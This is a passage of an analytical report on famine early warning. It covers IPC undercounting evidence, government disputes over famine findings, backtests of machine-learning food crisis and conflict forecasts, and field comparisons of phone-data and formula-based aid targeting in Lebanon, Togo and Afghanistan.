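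In 2022 the IPC commissioned the first external study of its accuracy. The researchers concluded that no true measure of accuracy exists, so they tested for consistency instead, according to EDGE Lab (2024), the research group of one of them. They found no systematic bias in the IPC's projections, in contrast to the Somali results, but its assessments of current conditions tended to undercount people in crisis. They later pursued that finding in the paper on undercounting.

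### How a pile of areas at 15% reveals an undercount

Donors treat the 20% line between Phase 2 and Phase 3 as the start of urgent need, so a committee unsure about an area has a reason to care which side the area falls on. Michelson and colleagues examined 9,394 assessments made between 2017 and 2023 and found the suspicious cluster described earlier, just below that line.

The method comes from tax research. If the tax rate jumps at a certain income, and unusually many people report earning slightly less than that, some of them are probably adjusting what they report, because true incomes would not naturally cluster there. Hunger rates would not naturally cluster just below 20% either, because that threshold is an administrative convention.

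Committees usually round their estimates to the nearest 5%, so the researchers counted the areas with 5%, 10%, 15% and so on of their people in crisis. They then fitted a smooth curve to these counts, leaving out those near the threshold one at a time, to estimate what each count would be without the threshold. At 15%, just below the threshold, there were 46% more areas than the curve predicted. There were 3% fewer than predicted at 20%, 15% fewer at 25% and 19% fewer at 30%. Together, the missing areas roughly equal the surplus at 15%.

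A common complaint in 21 interviews with people who knew the IPC well was that committees inflate their figures to attract money. Inflation would have produced a cluster at 20% or just above it, but the figures clustered below 20%. Rounding is unlikely to explain this, since 15% and 20% are equally round numbers and the cluster also appeared in figures that committees had not rounded.

But the shortfall at 20% was too small to distinguish from chance, so the missing areas seem to come mostly from 25% and 30%. Either committees sometimes move an area down by more than one step, or they move many areas down a little, and others from above replace those leaving 20%. The counts are consistent with both explanations. They also don't support the claim in the manuscript's discussion that 46% of locations now in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3 or worse. The surplus is 46% of the number of areas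 expected at 15% but only about a third of the number recorded there, and Phase 2 also includes areas with lower shares.

The estimate that the IPC misses one person in five comes from a separate analysis. For 1,849 assessments in 15 countries, the researchers obtained the survey indicators that the committees had seen. These often differ: in a single district, a measure of diet might put 30% of people in crisis, a measure of coping 24% and a measure of severe hunger 12%. The researchers compared the plain average, here 22%, with the committee's figure.

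These averages add up to the 293.1 million people cited earlier, compared with 226.9 million in the official assessments. The difference of 66.2 million is 29% of the official figure and 23% of the higher one, and the second percentage is the source of "one in five". Both totals combine assessments from different dates between 2020 and 2022 and count some people more than once, so neither is the number of people who were hungry at any one time. Using the worst indicator in each place instead of the average raises the total to 488.2 million, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

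The researchers roughly calculate that bunching below the 20% line accounts for only about 4.3 million of the 66.2 million people in the gap, or 6.5%. The bunching at 15% is good evidence that committees lean towards caution, but most of the estimated undercount depends on accepting the average of the indicators as a fair standard.

This interpretation is open to dispute because the IPC trains its analysts not to average indicators, since any one of them can mislead in a particular place. Eating wild plants, for example, is a sign of distress in some areas and an ordinary habit in others. The researchers partly addressed this by dropping each indicator in turn, which did not change the result. They also tested whether committees in Afghanistan had lowered their figures because they expected food aid, and found only a weak link that they could not rule out. The strongest support for their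 interpretation is that the undercount grew as the indicators disagreed more, as it would if committees were being cautious.

The study found no undercount in Phase 4 or worse, where the IPC's guidance is clearer, and this may be its most important result for war zones. However, its sample with survey data contained only one case of Phase 5, so it provides little evidence about whether committees miss famines.

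If later assessments are too low, some projections that looked too severe may have been right, which complicates the accuracy scores. This could be true of a number of Phase 3 projections in Somalia, but probably not many of the Phase 4 ones. Modellers can't simply correct their training data, because the method shows that committees placed too many areas at 15% but doesn't identify which ones.

### Governments that dispute the findings

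Committees that assess famine have good reason to expect challenges to their findings. On 23 December 2024, FEWS NET issued an alert that famine was unfolding in northern Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, objected that only 7,000–15,000 civilians remained there, not the 65,000–75,000 assumed in the alert. FEWS NET withdrew the alert at the request of USAID, which funded it.

The objection had merit. At the famine threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day, the higher population estimate would mean 13 to 15 deaths a day and the lower one would mean one to three. The same number of trucks would also have provided more food per person if the population was smaller. But famine depends on rates, so a smaller population does not rule it out, and the funder had the warning taken down before analysts had settled the question.

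Also that December, Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC, accusing it of issuing unreliable reports that undermined the country's sovereignty and dignity. The next day, the IPC published findings of famine in five areas of Sudan. The government was a party to the war and also normally took part in the committee that classifies hunger there. The IPC has continued to publish on Sudan, but without the government in the consensus, it loses some of the access and local acceptance that the process is meant to provide.

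When the IPC found famine in Gaza Governorate in August 2025, Israel's foreign ministry accused it of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% for Gaza and of ignoring the criterion on deaths. The IPC replied that it had not changed its standards. The 30% threshold applies when surveyors measure children's weight and height, and the 15% threshold when they measure upper-arm circumference, which is quicker and more practical in a war. For a finding "with reasonable evidence", the IPC's rules allow some judgement about deaths. The accusation that the IPC made a special rule for Gaza is therefore wrong, though the finding did rest partly on inference about deaths that nobody had fully counted.

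### When the assessments stop

A government can also stop famine projections by cutting off their funding. The Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid shut down FEWS NET in early 2025, for six months according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). When FEWS NET relaunched its website, it called the shutdown "a brief pause" and promised to restore full coverage in the following months. In January 2026 the global map on FEWS NET's website still showed projections from October 2024, which ran only to May 2025.

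NPR reported on 1 September 2026 that FEWS NET had published nothing on Gaza's hunger crisis since autumn 2025 and had paused its reports on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen over the summer. The United States had cut aid to those three countries. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who now runs Refugees International, accused the administration of not wanting to see the damage from its decisions. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. In late November, two UN agencies listed Somalia and Yemen among the five places facing the gravest hunger threats (Schoenthaler, 2026, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*).

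The loss extends beyond one network. The global report lacked usable data for 18 of 65 selected countries and territories, and its country coverage was the lowest in a decade, according to *Global food security monitoring goes dark*. It was also the first report to confirm two famines at once since IPC reporting began.

Tim Hoffine, a FEWS NET manager quoted by Button, warns against relying too heavily on a single source, such as a government's price data, because systems that do so "will break if that source disappears." The same is true of models and funds that rely on FEWS NET. A model can keep producing forecasts after the official assessments stop, but there will be no new official assessments to score them against.

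US funding once helped WFP feed about 2 million people a month in Somalia, and NPR reports that the number has fallen to 350,000. If earlier projections looked too severe because aid kept averting the worst outcomes, the difference between projections and later assessments should shrink now that so much of the aid has gone. If the difference persists, analysts were probably overestimating the danger all along. Testing this would require an unbroken series of projections and assessments through the cuts, but FEWS NET's series has gaps in both 2025 and 2026.

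## Machine-learning forecasts tested on past food crises and displacement

In a backtest, researchers train a model on the earlier months of a record of past crises and compare its forecasts with the later months, which they hid from it. For example, a model forecasting three months ahead whether a district would be in Phase 3 or worse in May 2021 may use only data up to February 2021. The researchers score the forecast against the phase that analysts assigned for May, which may itself be wrong, and compare the score with that of the persistence baseline.

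Machefer and colleagues have run the widest such test of food crises. They moved a four-month test window forward through the years and trained each time on everything before it, so every observation served as test data exactly once. Modellers also must choose settings, such as how deep the decision trees grow and how many inputs to keep. If they try dozens of settings and report the best test score, that score is partly due to luck. The team therefore chose its settings at each step on three smaller windows inside the training period, before using the test window. Statisticians call this nested cross-validation.

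The inputs cover 80 countries from 2007 to 2024, but researchers can train and score a model only where someone has assigned a food-insecurity phase. FEWS NET phases cover 28 of the countries, and phases from the IPC and its West African counterpart cover 49. Both series stop by May 2024, so the test doesn't include the famines of 2025 or the collapse in aid.

### A large lead over no skill, a small one over no change

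The team tested six kinds of model, from a simple regression to TabPFN, a pre-trained neural network designed for tables of data. TabPFN did best. In areas whose status changed at least once, its PR-AUC was 0.87 on IPC phases, compared with 0.53 for a model with no skill, and 0.84 on FEWS NET phases, compared with 0.39. The team reports an overall gain over no skill of 15 to 50 percentage points.

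Persistence is a harder baseline to beat. Over all areas, TabPFN classified 87% of observations correctly on IPC phases, and persistence 84%. On FEWS NET phases, both scored 90%, while HistXGBoost, the boosted-tree model that the team used for the rest of the study, scored 87%. Even in the areas that changed, persistence had a slightly higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on FEWS NET phases (0.74, against 0.72 for both models).

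The models outperform persistence more clearly on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. On FEWS NET phases, TabPFN scored 0.08 and persistence 0.10. But persistence forecasts are only yes or no, so each mistake has a squared error of 1, whereas a model that gives a 70% chance of crisis when none occurs has a squared error of only 0.49. Machefer and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the models an advantage.

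As a rough calculation for FEWS NET's phases, suppose a forecaster repeats the last assessment but claims to be only 90% sure of it, in line with its past accuracy. Each correct forecast then has a squared error of 0.01 and each mistake 0.81, for an average of 0.09. That is better than HistXGBoost's 0.10 and nearly as good as TabPFN's score. The same adjustment on IPC phases gives about 0.13, which is worse than the two models' 0.10 and 0.11. The models seem to improve meaningfully on repeating the last assessment for IPC phases, but very little for FEWS NET's.

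When the team withheld the previous assessment from the models that tolerate missing data, scores fell by no more than 7 points. This result gets less attention, but it may be the most useful one for wars, because an agency could still get a forecast for an area where analysts had stopped working, though nobody could then check it.

Skill also barely changed between forecasts three, six and nine months ahead. A model that detected approaching shocks should forecast them better at three months than at nine, so the flat skill suggests that much of the score comes from learning which places are usually in crisis.

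The study also provides weak evidence that such models lose accuracy over time without retraining. To analyse what drives the forecasts, the team trained HistXGBoost once, on data from before January 2023, and tested it on the following 17 months. Its PR-AUC was 0.72 on FEWS NET phases and 0.80 on IPC phases, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 when the team kept retraining it. The mix of countries and the frequency of crises may have differed between the two tests, so the lack of retraining is only one possible explanation for the lower scores.

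### Why Yemen scores 0.995 and Nigeria 0.429

HistXGBoost's PR-AUC was much higher in Yemen than in Nigeria, even though Nigeria supplied more than 11,000 test observations. On FEWS NET phases it was 0.995 in Yemen and 0.691 in Nigeria, and on IPC phases it was 0.938 in Yemen and 0.429 in Nigeria. Yemen scored higher mainly because nearly all of it was in crisis nearly all the time, so a forecaster with no skill would have scored 0.964 there on FEWS NET phases.

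The table lists the FEWS NET results of Machefer and colleagues for seven countries and adds two comparisons, the gain over no skill and the Brier score of a constant forecast. The constant forecast gives every area in a country the same probability, equal to the share of observations in crisis.

| Country | Share in crisis | PR-AUC | Gain over no skill (points) | Model's Brier score | Constant forecast's Brier score |
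|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 96.4% | 0.995 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| South Sudan | 91.6% | 0.957 | 4 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Somalia | 35.5% | 0.604 | 25 | 0.265 | 0.229 |
| Afghanistan | 29.3% | 0.404 | 11 | 0.290 | 0.207 |
| Sudan | 25.2% | 0.548 | 30 | 0.182 | 0.188 |
| Kenya | 9.1% | 0.807 | 72 | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| Nigeria | 6.5% | 0.691 | 63 | 0.046 | 0.061 |

Nigeria is one of the model's successes when judged by improvement over a no-skill forecast, while Yemen left almost no room for improvement. South Sudan also left little room, because flagging every area in every month there would give an F1 score of 0.956. The model scored 0.957, using a cut-off that the team chose after seeing the results.

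The Brier scores are more worrying, because in Somalia and Afghanistan the model's probabilities were less accurate than a constant forecast equal to the average crisis rate. This comparison favours the constant, since nobody could have known the average in advance. The model still ranked areas better than chance in both countries, but it got the general level of risk badly wrong. In Afghanistan the likely cause is label shift, since crises became much more common over the period. Such errors matter to any fund that pays out when the forecast exceeds a fixed probability.

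Machefer and colleagues conclude that a single global model is unlikely to suit countries with such different crisis rates. They suggest separate models for different groups of countries, and training methods that penalise missing a rare crisis more heavily.

### Emergencies were too rare to forecast

The team also tried to forecast Phase 4 or worse, and escalation, meaning a move into crisis or into a deeper one, but neither forecast worked. In half of the test windows, fewer than 5% of observations were positive. In a typical FEWS NET window with complete data, about 1% of 1,570 observations, or around 16, were in Phase 4 or worse. A model that identifies eight of them has a recall of 50%, and identifying three more by chance would raise it to 69%.

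The published scores leave a serious gap for agencies working in wars because they measure how well models answer an easier question than the one these agencies face. Agencies can tell without a model that most of Yemen is in Phase 3 or worse. An agency with food for a third of the districts needs to know which ones are about to reach Phase 4 or 5.

### Good signals can be poor levers

The study's central finding, about what drives the forecasts, relies on SHAP, a method that divides each forecast among the inputs. If a model gives one district a 70% chance of crisis when its average forecast is 40%, SHAP might attribute 15 of the extra 30 points to food prices, 10 to displacement and 5 to poor rain. Averaging the size of these contributions over many forecasts gives each input an importance score.

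The team then separately estimated how much an area's risk of crisis rises three months after an unusually bad month. They counted a month as bad if an input was at least one standard deviation worse than the area's norm, and compared each area's bad months with its other months. To make the comparison fair, they used one model of how likely a bad month was and another of how likely a crisis was. The method gives a sound estimate if either model is right, provided that no unmeasured factor affects both bad months and crises.

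Effects in the table are changes in the probability of crisis, in percentage points.

| Input | Importance score | Effect, IPC phases | Effect, FEWS NET phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food price level | 2.71 | None detected | Could not estimate |
| National risk index | 2.05 | Could not estimate | Could not estimate |
| Low rainfall over the past year | 1.63 | +1.9 | None detected |
| Number of people displaced by conflict | 0.88 | Could not estimate | Could not estimate |
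| Food price spike | 0.59 | +1.0 | None detected |
| Dry soil | 0.41 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Conflict events (ACLED database) | 0.35 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Drought events | 0.24 | None detected | +4.6 |
| Conflict events (UCDP database) | 0.16 | +4.9 | +3.4 |

Conflict events recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) had the lowest importance score of any input but the largest effect on IPC phases. If 1,000 areas had an unusually violent month, about 49 more of them would be in crisis three months later than if the month had been ordinary.

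The two rankings differ because a factor can help predict crises without being a major cause of them, and vice versa. The general level of food prices helps a model sort districts because it separates places that are chronically expensive and poor from places that are not. But the level changes slowly, so it does little to explain why a district falls into crisis in April rather than January. Violence is absent from most districts in most months, so it adds little to the average forecast, even if it does great damage where it breaks out.

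An agency that treated the importance scores as a list of priorities would put conflict events at the bottom and direct its money towards long-standing disadvantages that cannot change within three months. Machefer and colleagues warn against using the scores this way. Their estimates of effects are more useful for timing, since an agency cannot stop the shelling but can release money when it starts.

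Averages also hide how much conflict affects the model's forecasts in particular wars. Conflict was the leading signal in 45% of Sudan's areas, and in Palestine its weight in the forecasts rose by 79% in October 2023.

### How far to trust the effects

The estimates are fragile. A factor missing from the data could account for the entire 4.9 points if it made a violent month and a crisis each about 1.4 times as likely. A blockade or the collapse of a local government could easily do that. For nearly half of the observations behind this figure, the estimated chance of a violent month was below 5% or above 95%, so there are few similar months with the opposite outcome to compare them with. News of fighting may also lead analysts to assign a higher phase before hunger itself has changed.

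One strength of the conflict result is that it appears with both event databases and both sets of phases. The results for rainfall, price spikes and drought events do not hold across both sets of phases, which weakens the study's claim that climate is the one area where signals and causes match. The results for dry soil and high temperatures do hold across both.

Another problem with the forecast scores is that Machefer and colleagues filled gaps in the economic data before splitting it into training and test periods, so some filled values may contain information from the future. Suppose sorghum cost $1 a kilo in March and $4 in June, and nobody recorded April or May. Drawing a straight line between the two gives $2 for April and $3 for May, so a forecast supposedly made in May would rely partly on June's price. The researchers expect the effect to be minor because most gaps are short and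 the series are smooth. That is reasonable for most of the 80 countries, but less so for a town under siege.

### Earlier models

In *Predicting Food Crises*, Andree, Chamorro and colleagues (2020) used machine learning to forecast food crises for the World Bank. The work was background to the Bank's Famine Action Mechanism, a plan to tie early warnings to funding. Machefer and colleagues report that previous models covered at most 21 countries and that nearly all were trained on FEWS NET phases.

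WFP's HungerMap is a public map built on daily phone surveys in almost 20 countries. WFP researchers used machine learning to estimate current food consumption from other data, and later to forecast it. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (Herteux, Räth and colleagues, 2023) predicted the share of households with too little to eat in regions of Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen for each of the next 60 days. This share is a more direct measure of hunger than an official phase. By day 60, the best model's typical error was 4.9 percentage points.

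Whether an error of 4.9 points is good depends on how much the regions' levels changed, and most hardly changed. For a region that stays within 3 points of its starting level, a forecast of no change would be more accurate. Encouragingly, the best model's lead over the others widened when conditions got much worse. However, the test gave the models data sooner than they would have received it in practice.

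In *Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams*, Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2021) tested whether news coverage helped to predict new food crises in 15 fragile states. They searched 11.2 million articles for phrases linked to hunger, such as floods, pests or fighting, and counted how often these appeared alongside the name of each district. With precision fixed at 80%, a model using conventional data predicted 54% of 1,797 new crises, and adding the news counts raised this to 86%.

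The combined model also flagged 47 of the 48 outbreaks that reached Phase 4 or 5, although it did not have to predict their severity. In Jamaame, a district in southern Somalia, news coverage of violence began to increase five months before the phase worsened in 2011, but the conflict database recorded no deaths there until the summer of 2012.

The Jamaame case suggests that news can fill some of the gaps that war leaves in official data. But the articles were all in English, the benefit varied between countries partly because press coverage varied, and a besieging force can also keep reporters out.

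### What IFPRI's 94.1% counts

In 2025 the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) presented a model that forecasts IPC phases up to a year ahead from prices, weather, conflict and other data. It correctly identified 94.1% of cases in Phase 3 (crisis) or worse, according to IFPRI's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* (2025). This figure is recall, not overall accuracy, and means that the model missed about 59 of every 1,000 cases that the IPC had placed in crisis or worse.

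IFPRI also reports a precision of 77.5%, so those 941 correct alarms would come with about 273 false ones. Neither number separates new crises from ongoing ones that a persistence forecast would also have flagged.

A later version was tested more strictly, with all of 2025 held back and 52 countries included. Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis* (2026) reports a recall of 92.9% for current conditions and 87–89% for forecasts. Precision was 61% for current conditions and about 70% for forecasts three months ahead. The F2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision, stayed at 0.83–0.84. Flagging every area would score 0.83 if half of them were in crisis, so the F2 score alone is weak evidence of skill.

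The reported accuracy for current conditions, 0.55, is also puzzling, because a recall of 92.9% and a precision of 61% imply an accuracy of at least about 58%, even if the model never correctly identified a calm area. The 0.55 must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the exact phase.

Conflict also ranked low in this model's importance scores, which Food Security Portal calls surprising. A possible explanation, based on the work of Machefer and colleagues, is that a rare shock can matter greatly but contribute little to the average forecast. IFPRI's own team had earlier found that conflict was one of the most important factors. They estimated that a 10% rise in conflict intensity was associated with a 31% chance that people in Phase 2 would fall into Phase 3 or worse.

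### Forecasting violence and flight

If violence pushes districts into crisis, a forecast of violence could give agencies more time. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, which publishes monthly forecasts of conflict deaths up to three years ahead. PRIO listed five places where fighting was already under way as likely to see the most battle deaths in 2026: Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria.

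The VIEWS team has twice invited other researchers to compete. In the first contest, entrants forecast the change in the number of deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that a forecast of no change beat most of the entries on common measures. Even sophisticated models missed outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

For the second contest, 13 teams submitted a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and near-certainty of one death have almost the same average, but they call for different preparations. The teams had to forecast July 2024 to June 2025 from data ending in April 2024, so they could not tune their models to the answers. As of February 2025, according to PRIO, the leader at both national and local level was Conflictology, a benchmark that uses each place's own recent death counts as the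 forecast.

Part of the difficulty is how researchers score forecasts. When deaths are rare, a forecast that gives no warning can score much better than one that does. Hegre and colleagues found no deaths in 87% of country-months, and in 99% of months for the small grid cells used in local forecasts. If one of 100 quiet districts suddenly has 10 deaths, forecasting zero everywhere gives a total error of 10. Forecasting one death in each district gives an error of 108, because it is wrong by one in 99 districts and by nine in the last.

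*The geometry of conflict* (2026) found the same thing with real data. Its model covered only zones with deaths in the previous 12 months, where most future deaths occurred. It could not predict new outbreaks, which accounted for about 10% of deaths. In zones without recent deaths, predicting zero still gave the lowest error. The paper suggests scoring models separately on these zones, with a large reward for predicting an outbreak correctly.

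Timing is also hard to predict. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes one of the stronger local entries in the contest, reports that its models predicted the location of deaths better than their timing. The models assigned higher risk to cells near active fighting but did not reliably identify the ones where violence followed. Such forecasts can support next year's budget for a war that has already begun, but they are much less useful for deciding where to store food before a new one.

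Aid agencies have also tried to forecast displacement directly. The Danish Refugee Council built its Foresight model with IBM to predict the total number of people displaced from a country one to three years ahead. In 2017, UNHCR began an experiment called Jetson to predict monthly arrivals in each region of Somalia. One input was the price of goats, because families often sold their animals before a long journey.

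Accuracy scores for forecasts of total displacement, like those for Yemen, need careful interpretation. If 2 million people are already displaced and another 200,000 flee, a forecast of no change is off by only 9%, although it misses everyone who has just fled. A model with a 10% error on the total could therefore be no better than assuming no change. Monthly arrivals are harder to forecast but more useful to an agency providing shelter.

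Good data on displacement are also scarce. In the dataset that Machefer and colleagues used, the figures for people displaced by conflict cover whole countries, so the team could not estimate the effect of displacement. A local forecast would have the same problem.

### Places nobody measured, and warnings nobody traced

Yanyan Liu, who leads the IFPRI work, hopes the model can fill gaps in conflict areas "where we cannot send people to go". A backtest has no assessments from those areas to compare with the forecasts. Researchers can simulate the gap by withholding the assessment of one district and forecasting it from the others. But analysts could assess that district because they could get in, or at least get reports out, and a sealed-off town may differ from it in ways that affect the forecast's accuracy.

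Data from places that later reopen would be a better test, though it would leave out places that never do. For example, the surveys that found severe malnutrition in Um Baru and Kernoi would have been a check on any forecast filed before them.

Measurement can also fail in places that teams reach. In East Africa in 2022, representative surveys missed how severe hunger had become in some households. The University of Maryland's *AI can help predict food crises* reports that analysts recognised it early only because they also looked at debts, livestock sales and the condition of the animals. The page summarises a commentary in *Nature Food* that recommends using AI to help analysts rather than replace them. The commentary's co-authors include Machefer and Vesco, who build such forecasts themselves.

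More frequent measurement may improve these models more than better algorithms would. Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition* that models relying on remote data have so far predicted acute malnutrition poorly. They explored whether regularly adding new malnutrition measurements to the training data would help, and report that it does. This is a problem for agencies that hoped a model would let them survey less.

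A backtest also cannot show whether a forecast would have changed anything, because it counts a correct warning as a success whether or not an agency would have acted on it. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, names the British, German and Canadian governments as users of the VIEWS forecasts, but explains that political sensitivities prevent the team from knowing what role the forecasts play in decisions. More than 2,300 people downloaded the forecasts from OCHA's data platform in 2025, which indicates interest but does not show whether anyone acted on them.

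Some obstacles to using these forecasts are technical. Vesco argues in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that practitioners need tools to understand the results of complex and opaque models. Other obstacles concern who takes part. PRIO rated the involvement of local and national organisations in its project at two out of five.

PRIO says it does not know how its forecasts are used, with one exception. It is developing a conflict index with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) for an anticipatory action fund, and the partners want the forecasts to feed automatically into the fund's decision rules. If they succeed, there will be a dated record of each forecast, each payment and what happened next. Evaluators could then check whether the money arrived early enough to help and whether it went to places that would otherwise have gone without.

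## Field comparisons of models that select households for aid

Researchers can test household selection models more directly than famine forecasts. They visit a sample of families, measure what each spends or owns, and count how many poor families the model would have left out. Detailed comparisons of this kind come from Lebanon, Togo and Afghanistan, and only Afghanistan was at war during the surveys.

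### From traits to a ranked list

The proxy means test for Dorrin subtracted a fixed sum for each trait. Many real formulas predict the logarithm of spending instead, so each trait multiplies the estimate. Altındağ, O’Connell and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*, built such a formula for Syrian refugees in Lebanon, where agencies used it to allocate more than $380 million of aid a year:

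log(spending per person) = p₀ + p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₖxₖ

Each x is a trait from the family's registration record, such as its share of young children or the schooling of its adults, and each p is a weight. The researchers set the weights with lasso, a form of regression that limits the total size of the weights and so drops traits that add little to the prediction. Families with predicted spending below $87 per person a month, the Lebanese government's estimate of the subsistence level, count as severely vulnerable.

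For example, a formula with invented weights might start at $150 and multiply by 0.90 for each young child and by 0.88 if a woman heads the household. A widow with four young children would score about $86.60 and just qualify. If the formula also multiplied by 1.15 for a mother who finished secondary school, her score would rise to about $99.60 and the family would get nothing, even if no employer in Lebanon recognised her certificate.

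The agency then ranks all families from the lowest score to the highest. If it can pay only the first 50,000, and the 50,000th family has a score of $71, the widow also gets no aid because her score is $86.60.

A phone-data model also produces a ranked list, but it uses phone companies' logs. These record the time and length of each call, the numbers involved and the nearest cell tower, but not what people said. Software turns the logs into hundreds of measures, such as how many contacts a person has or how often they call at night. Researchers survey a sample of subscribers to find out how poor they are, train a model to predict the answers from the phone measures, and use it to score everyone else on the network. In Togo and Afghanistan they used boosted decision trees, as Machefer and colleagues did for food crises. These models combine hundreds of trees, so a person cannot calculate a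 score by hand, as they can for the widow.

### Registration records in Lebanon

Altındağ and colleagues trained their formula on 4,364 households surveyed in April and May 2018, using spending as the measure of need. They compared it with a conventional proxy means test, which would require visiting every family to record its housing and possessions.

The formula left out 26.7% of the families below the $87 line, and 30.9% of the families it selected were above the line. The version with home visits did slightly better, at 24.3% and 28.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. About half of the surveyed families were below the line, so a lottery with the same number of places would have left out roughly 45% of the poor ones.

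Visiting 200,000 households at $25 each would cost $5 million. The same money would pay for about 2,300 more families in the cash programme, roughly as many as the visits would save from wrongful exclusion. Agencies could also close most of the gap by adding one question about housing type, which mainly separates families in flats from families in tents.

The team took two precautions that make these results more believable. After finishing the formula, it tested the predictions on 521 new families, whom interviewers visited in July 2018 without knowing their scores. Both error rates were 29–30%, slightly lower than earlier tests had suggested for the same districts. Aid also raises spending, which can make a family look too well off to need it, so the team included current aid among the possible traits, then set its weight to zero when scoring families for the next round.

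More elaborate machine learning did not help. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, cut the exclusion error to 23.1% but raised the inclusion error to 39.1%. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reported similar results in nine African countries. Simple regression explained from 12% of the variation in household welfare in Ethiopia to 50% in Burkina Faso, and boosted trees came within four percentage points of those results in every country. The traits recorded on the form seem to limit accuracy more than the choice of algorithm does.

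The refugees had fled a war, but Lebanon was not at war in 2018, and its currency still had a fixed exchange rate. The currency began to collapse the following year, so the test provides little evidence of how well the formula would work after such a shock.

The researchers also calculated the published errors as if everyone who scores below $87 gets help. UNHCR's and WFP's multi-purpose cash programmes supported about 56,000 families at the time, roughly half of the 110,000 that the researchers counted as severely vulnerable in their cost estimate. Even a perfect formula would have left the other half without that cash, although many of them received food aid.

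### Phone records in Togo

When Covid-19 reached Togo, which was not at war, the country had no register of poor households and no time to build one. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers helped the government extend Novissi, its emergency cash programme, to rural areas. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to pick the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative areas, and then used phone records to rank the people in them. The programme had money for 29% of those who registered.

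To test the ranking, the team surveyed 8,915 subscribers by phone in September 2020. The model left out 53% of the poorest 29%. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures (districts larger than cantons) until the money ran out would have left out 61% of that group, and doing the same in the poorest cantons would have left out 67%. A lottery would have left out 70%.

A phone survey could not cover spending in detail, so the team used a weak benchmark for this test, a proxy means test that explained only 48% of the variation in spending. A second test used spending itself, which interviewers had measured in person in 2018 and 2019, and simulated a nationwide programme for 4,171 households with phones. The phone model left out 50% of the poorest, compared with 52% when aid went to the poorest cantons and 48% when it went to agricultural workers. A proxy means test left out only 37%, but the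 researchers had built and tested it on the same survey, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

Many poor people never completed sign-up, so the model could not select them. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up, and 72% of those succeeded. The model selected about 61% of the poor people who signed up. If poor people tried and succeeded at the average rates, about 400 of every 1,000 poor voters tried to sign up, 290 succeeded and 180 were on the final list. The number on the list was probably lower, because 27% of sign-ups came from SIM cards with no recent activity to score.

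The study found no systematic tendency to wrongly exclude women more often than men. But that test covered only households with phones, and 71% of men in rural Togo owned a phone, compared with 33% of women.

### Afghan villages in 2015–16

*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) used surveys conducted between November 2015 and April 2016 in 80 of the poorest villages in Balkh, a northern province of Afghanistan. The government was fighting the Taliban at the time, but the aid programme had chosen relatively accessible villages where its staff could hold meetings and visit homes. The study therefore did not cover places that survey teams could not reach because of the war.

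The study judged each method against the programme's own list of "ultra-poor" households. Villagers first ranked one another by wealth, and staff then checked whether the poorest met at least three of six criteria, such as having no adult man with an income or having school-age children in paid work. The researchers could match 535 households to the records of one phone company. Of these, 27% were ultra-poor. The phone model left out 58% of the ultra-poor households, compared with 51% for an index of household possessions and 55% for measured spending.

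The task looks easier in these 535 households than it would be in practice, because the survey deliberately included extra ultra-poor families. In the villages as a whole, only about 6% of households were ultra-poor. With the same error rates in a village of 1,000 households, the phone model would select 25 of the 60 ultra-poor households and about 200 of the other 940, so about one selected household in nine would be ultra-poor. A stricter cut-off would select fewer of the others but miss more of the ultra-poor.

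The results also depended on how the programme treated families without phones. The phone model performed similarly to the conventional methods when the programme helped these families first, but only marginally better than a lottery when it put them last.

The table compares the models with a lottery, which is fairer than comparing their raw errors because the share of poor people differed between studies. The last column gives the proportion of the lottery's exclusion errors that each model avoided.

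| Setting | Who counted as poor | Model's exclusion error | Conventional alternative | Lottery | Lottery errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 2018 | Spending below $87 a month | 27% | Home visits, 24% | About 45% | About 40% |
| Rural Togo, 2020 | Poorest 29% on a proxy means test | 53% | Poorest prefectures, 61% | 70% | 24% |
| All Togo, 2018–19 | Poorest 29% by spending | 50% | Poorest cantons, 52% | 71% | 30% |
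| Balkh, 2015–16 | Programme's list of the ultra-poor | 58% | Possessions, 51% | 73% | 21% |

Every model beat a lottery, but the phone models still made at least 70% of the exclusion errors that a lottery would have made.

The Afghan result for spending makes the error rates in all of these studies harder to interpret. In Lebanon, spending is the standard for measuring need, yet in Balkh it missed more than half of the families that neighbours and programme staff had judged the poorest. A family may spend a lot because someone is ill or because it is borrowing. An exclusion error of 58% means that a model's selections differed from those based on one definition of need, and some of that difference may come from flaws in the definition.

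In Balkh, the methods also made largely different mistakes. Combining phone records, possessions and spending raised the AUC, a measure of how well a method ranks households, to 0.78, from 0.68–0.73 for any one source. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. An agency that can still visit people would therefore do better to add phone data to its surveys than to replace the surveys with phone data.

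### Scores that go out of date

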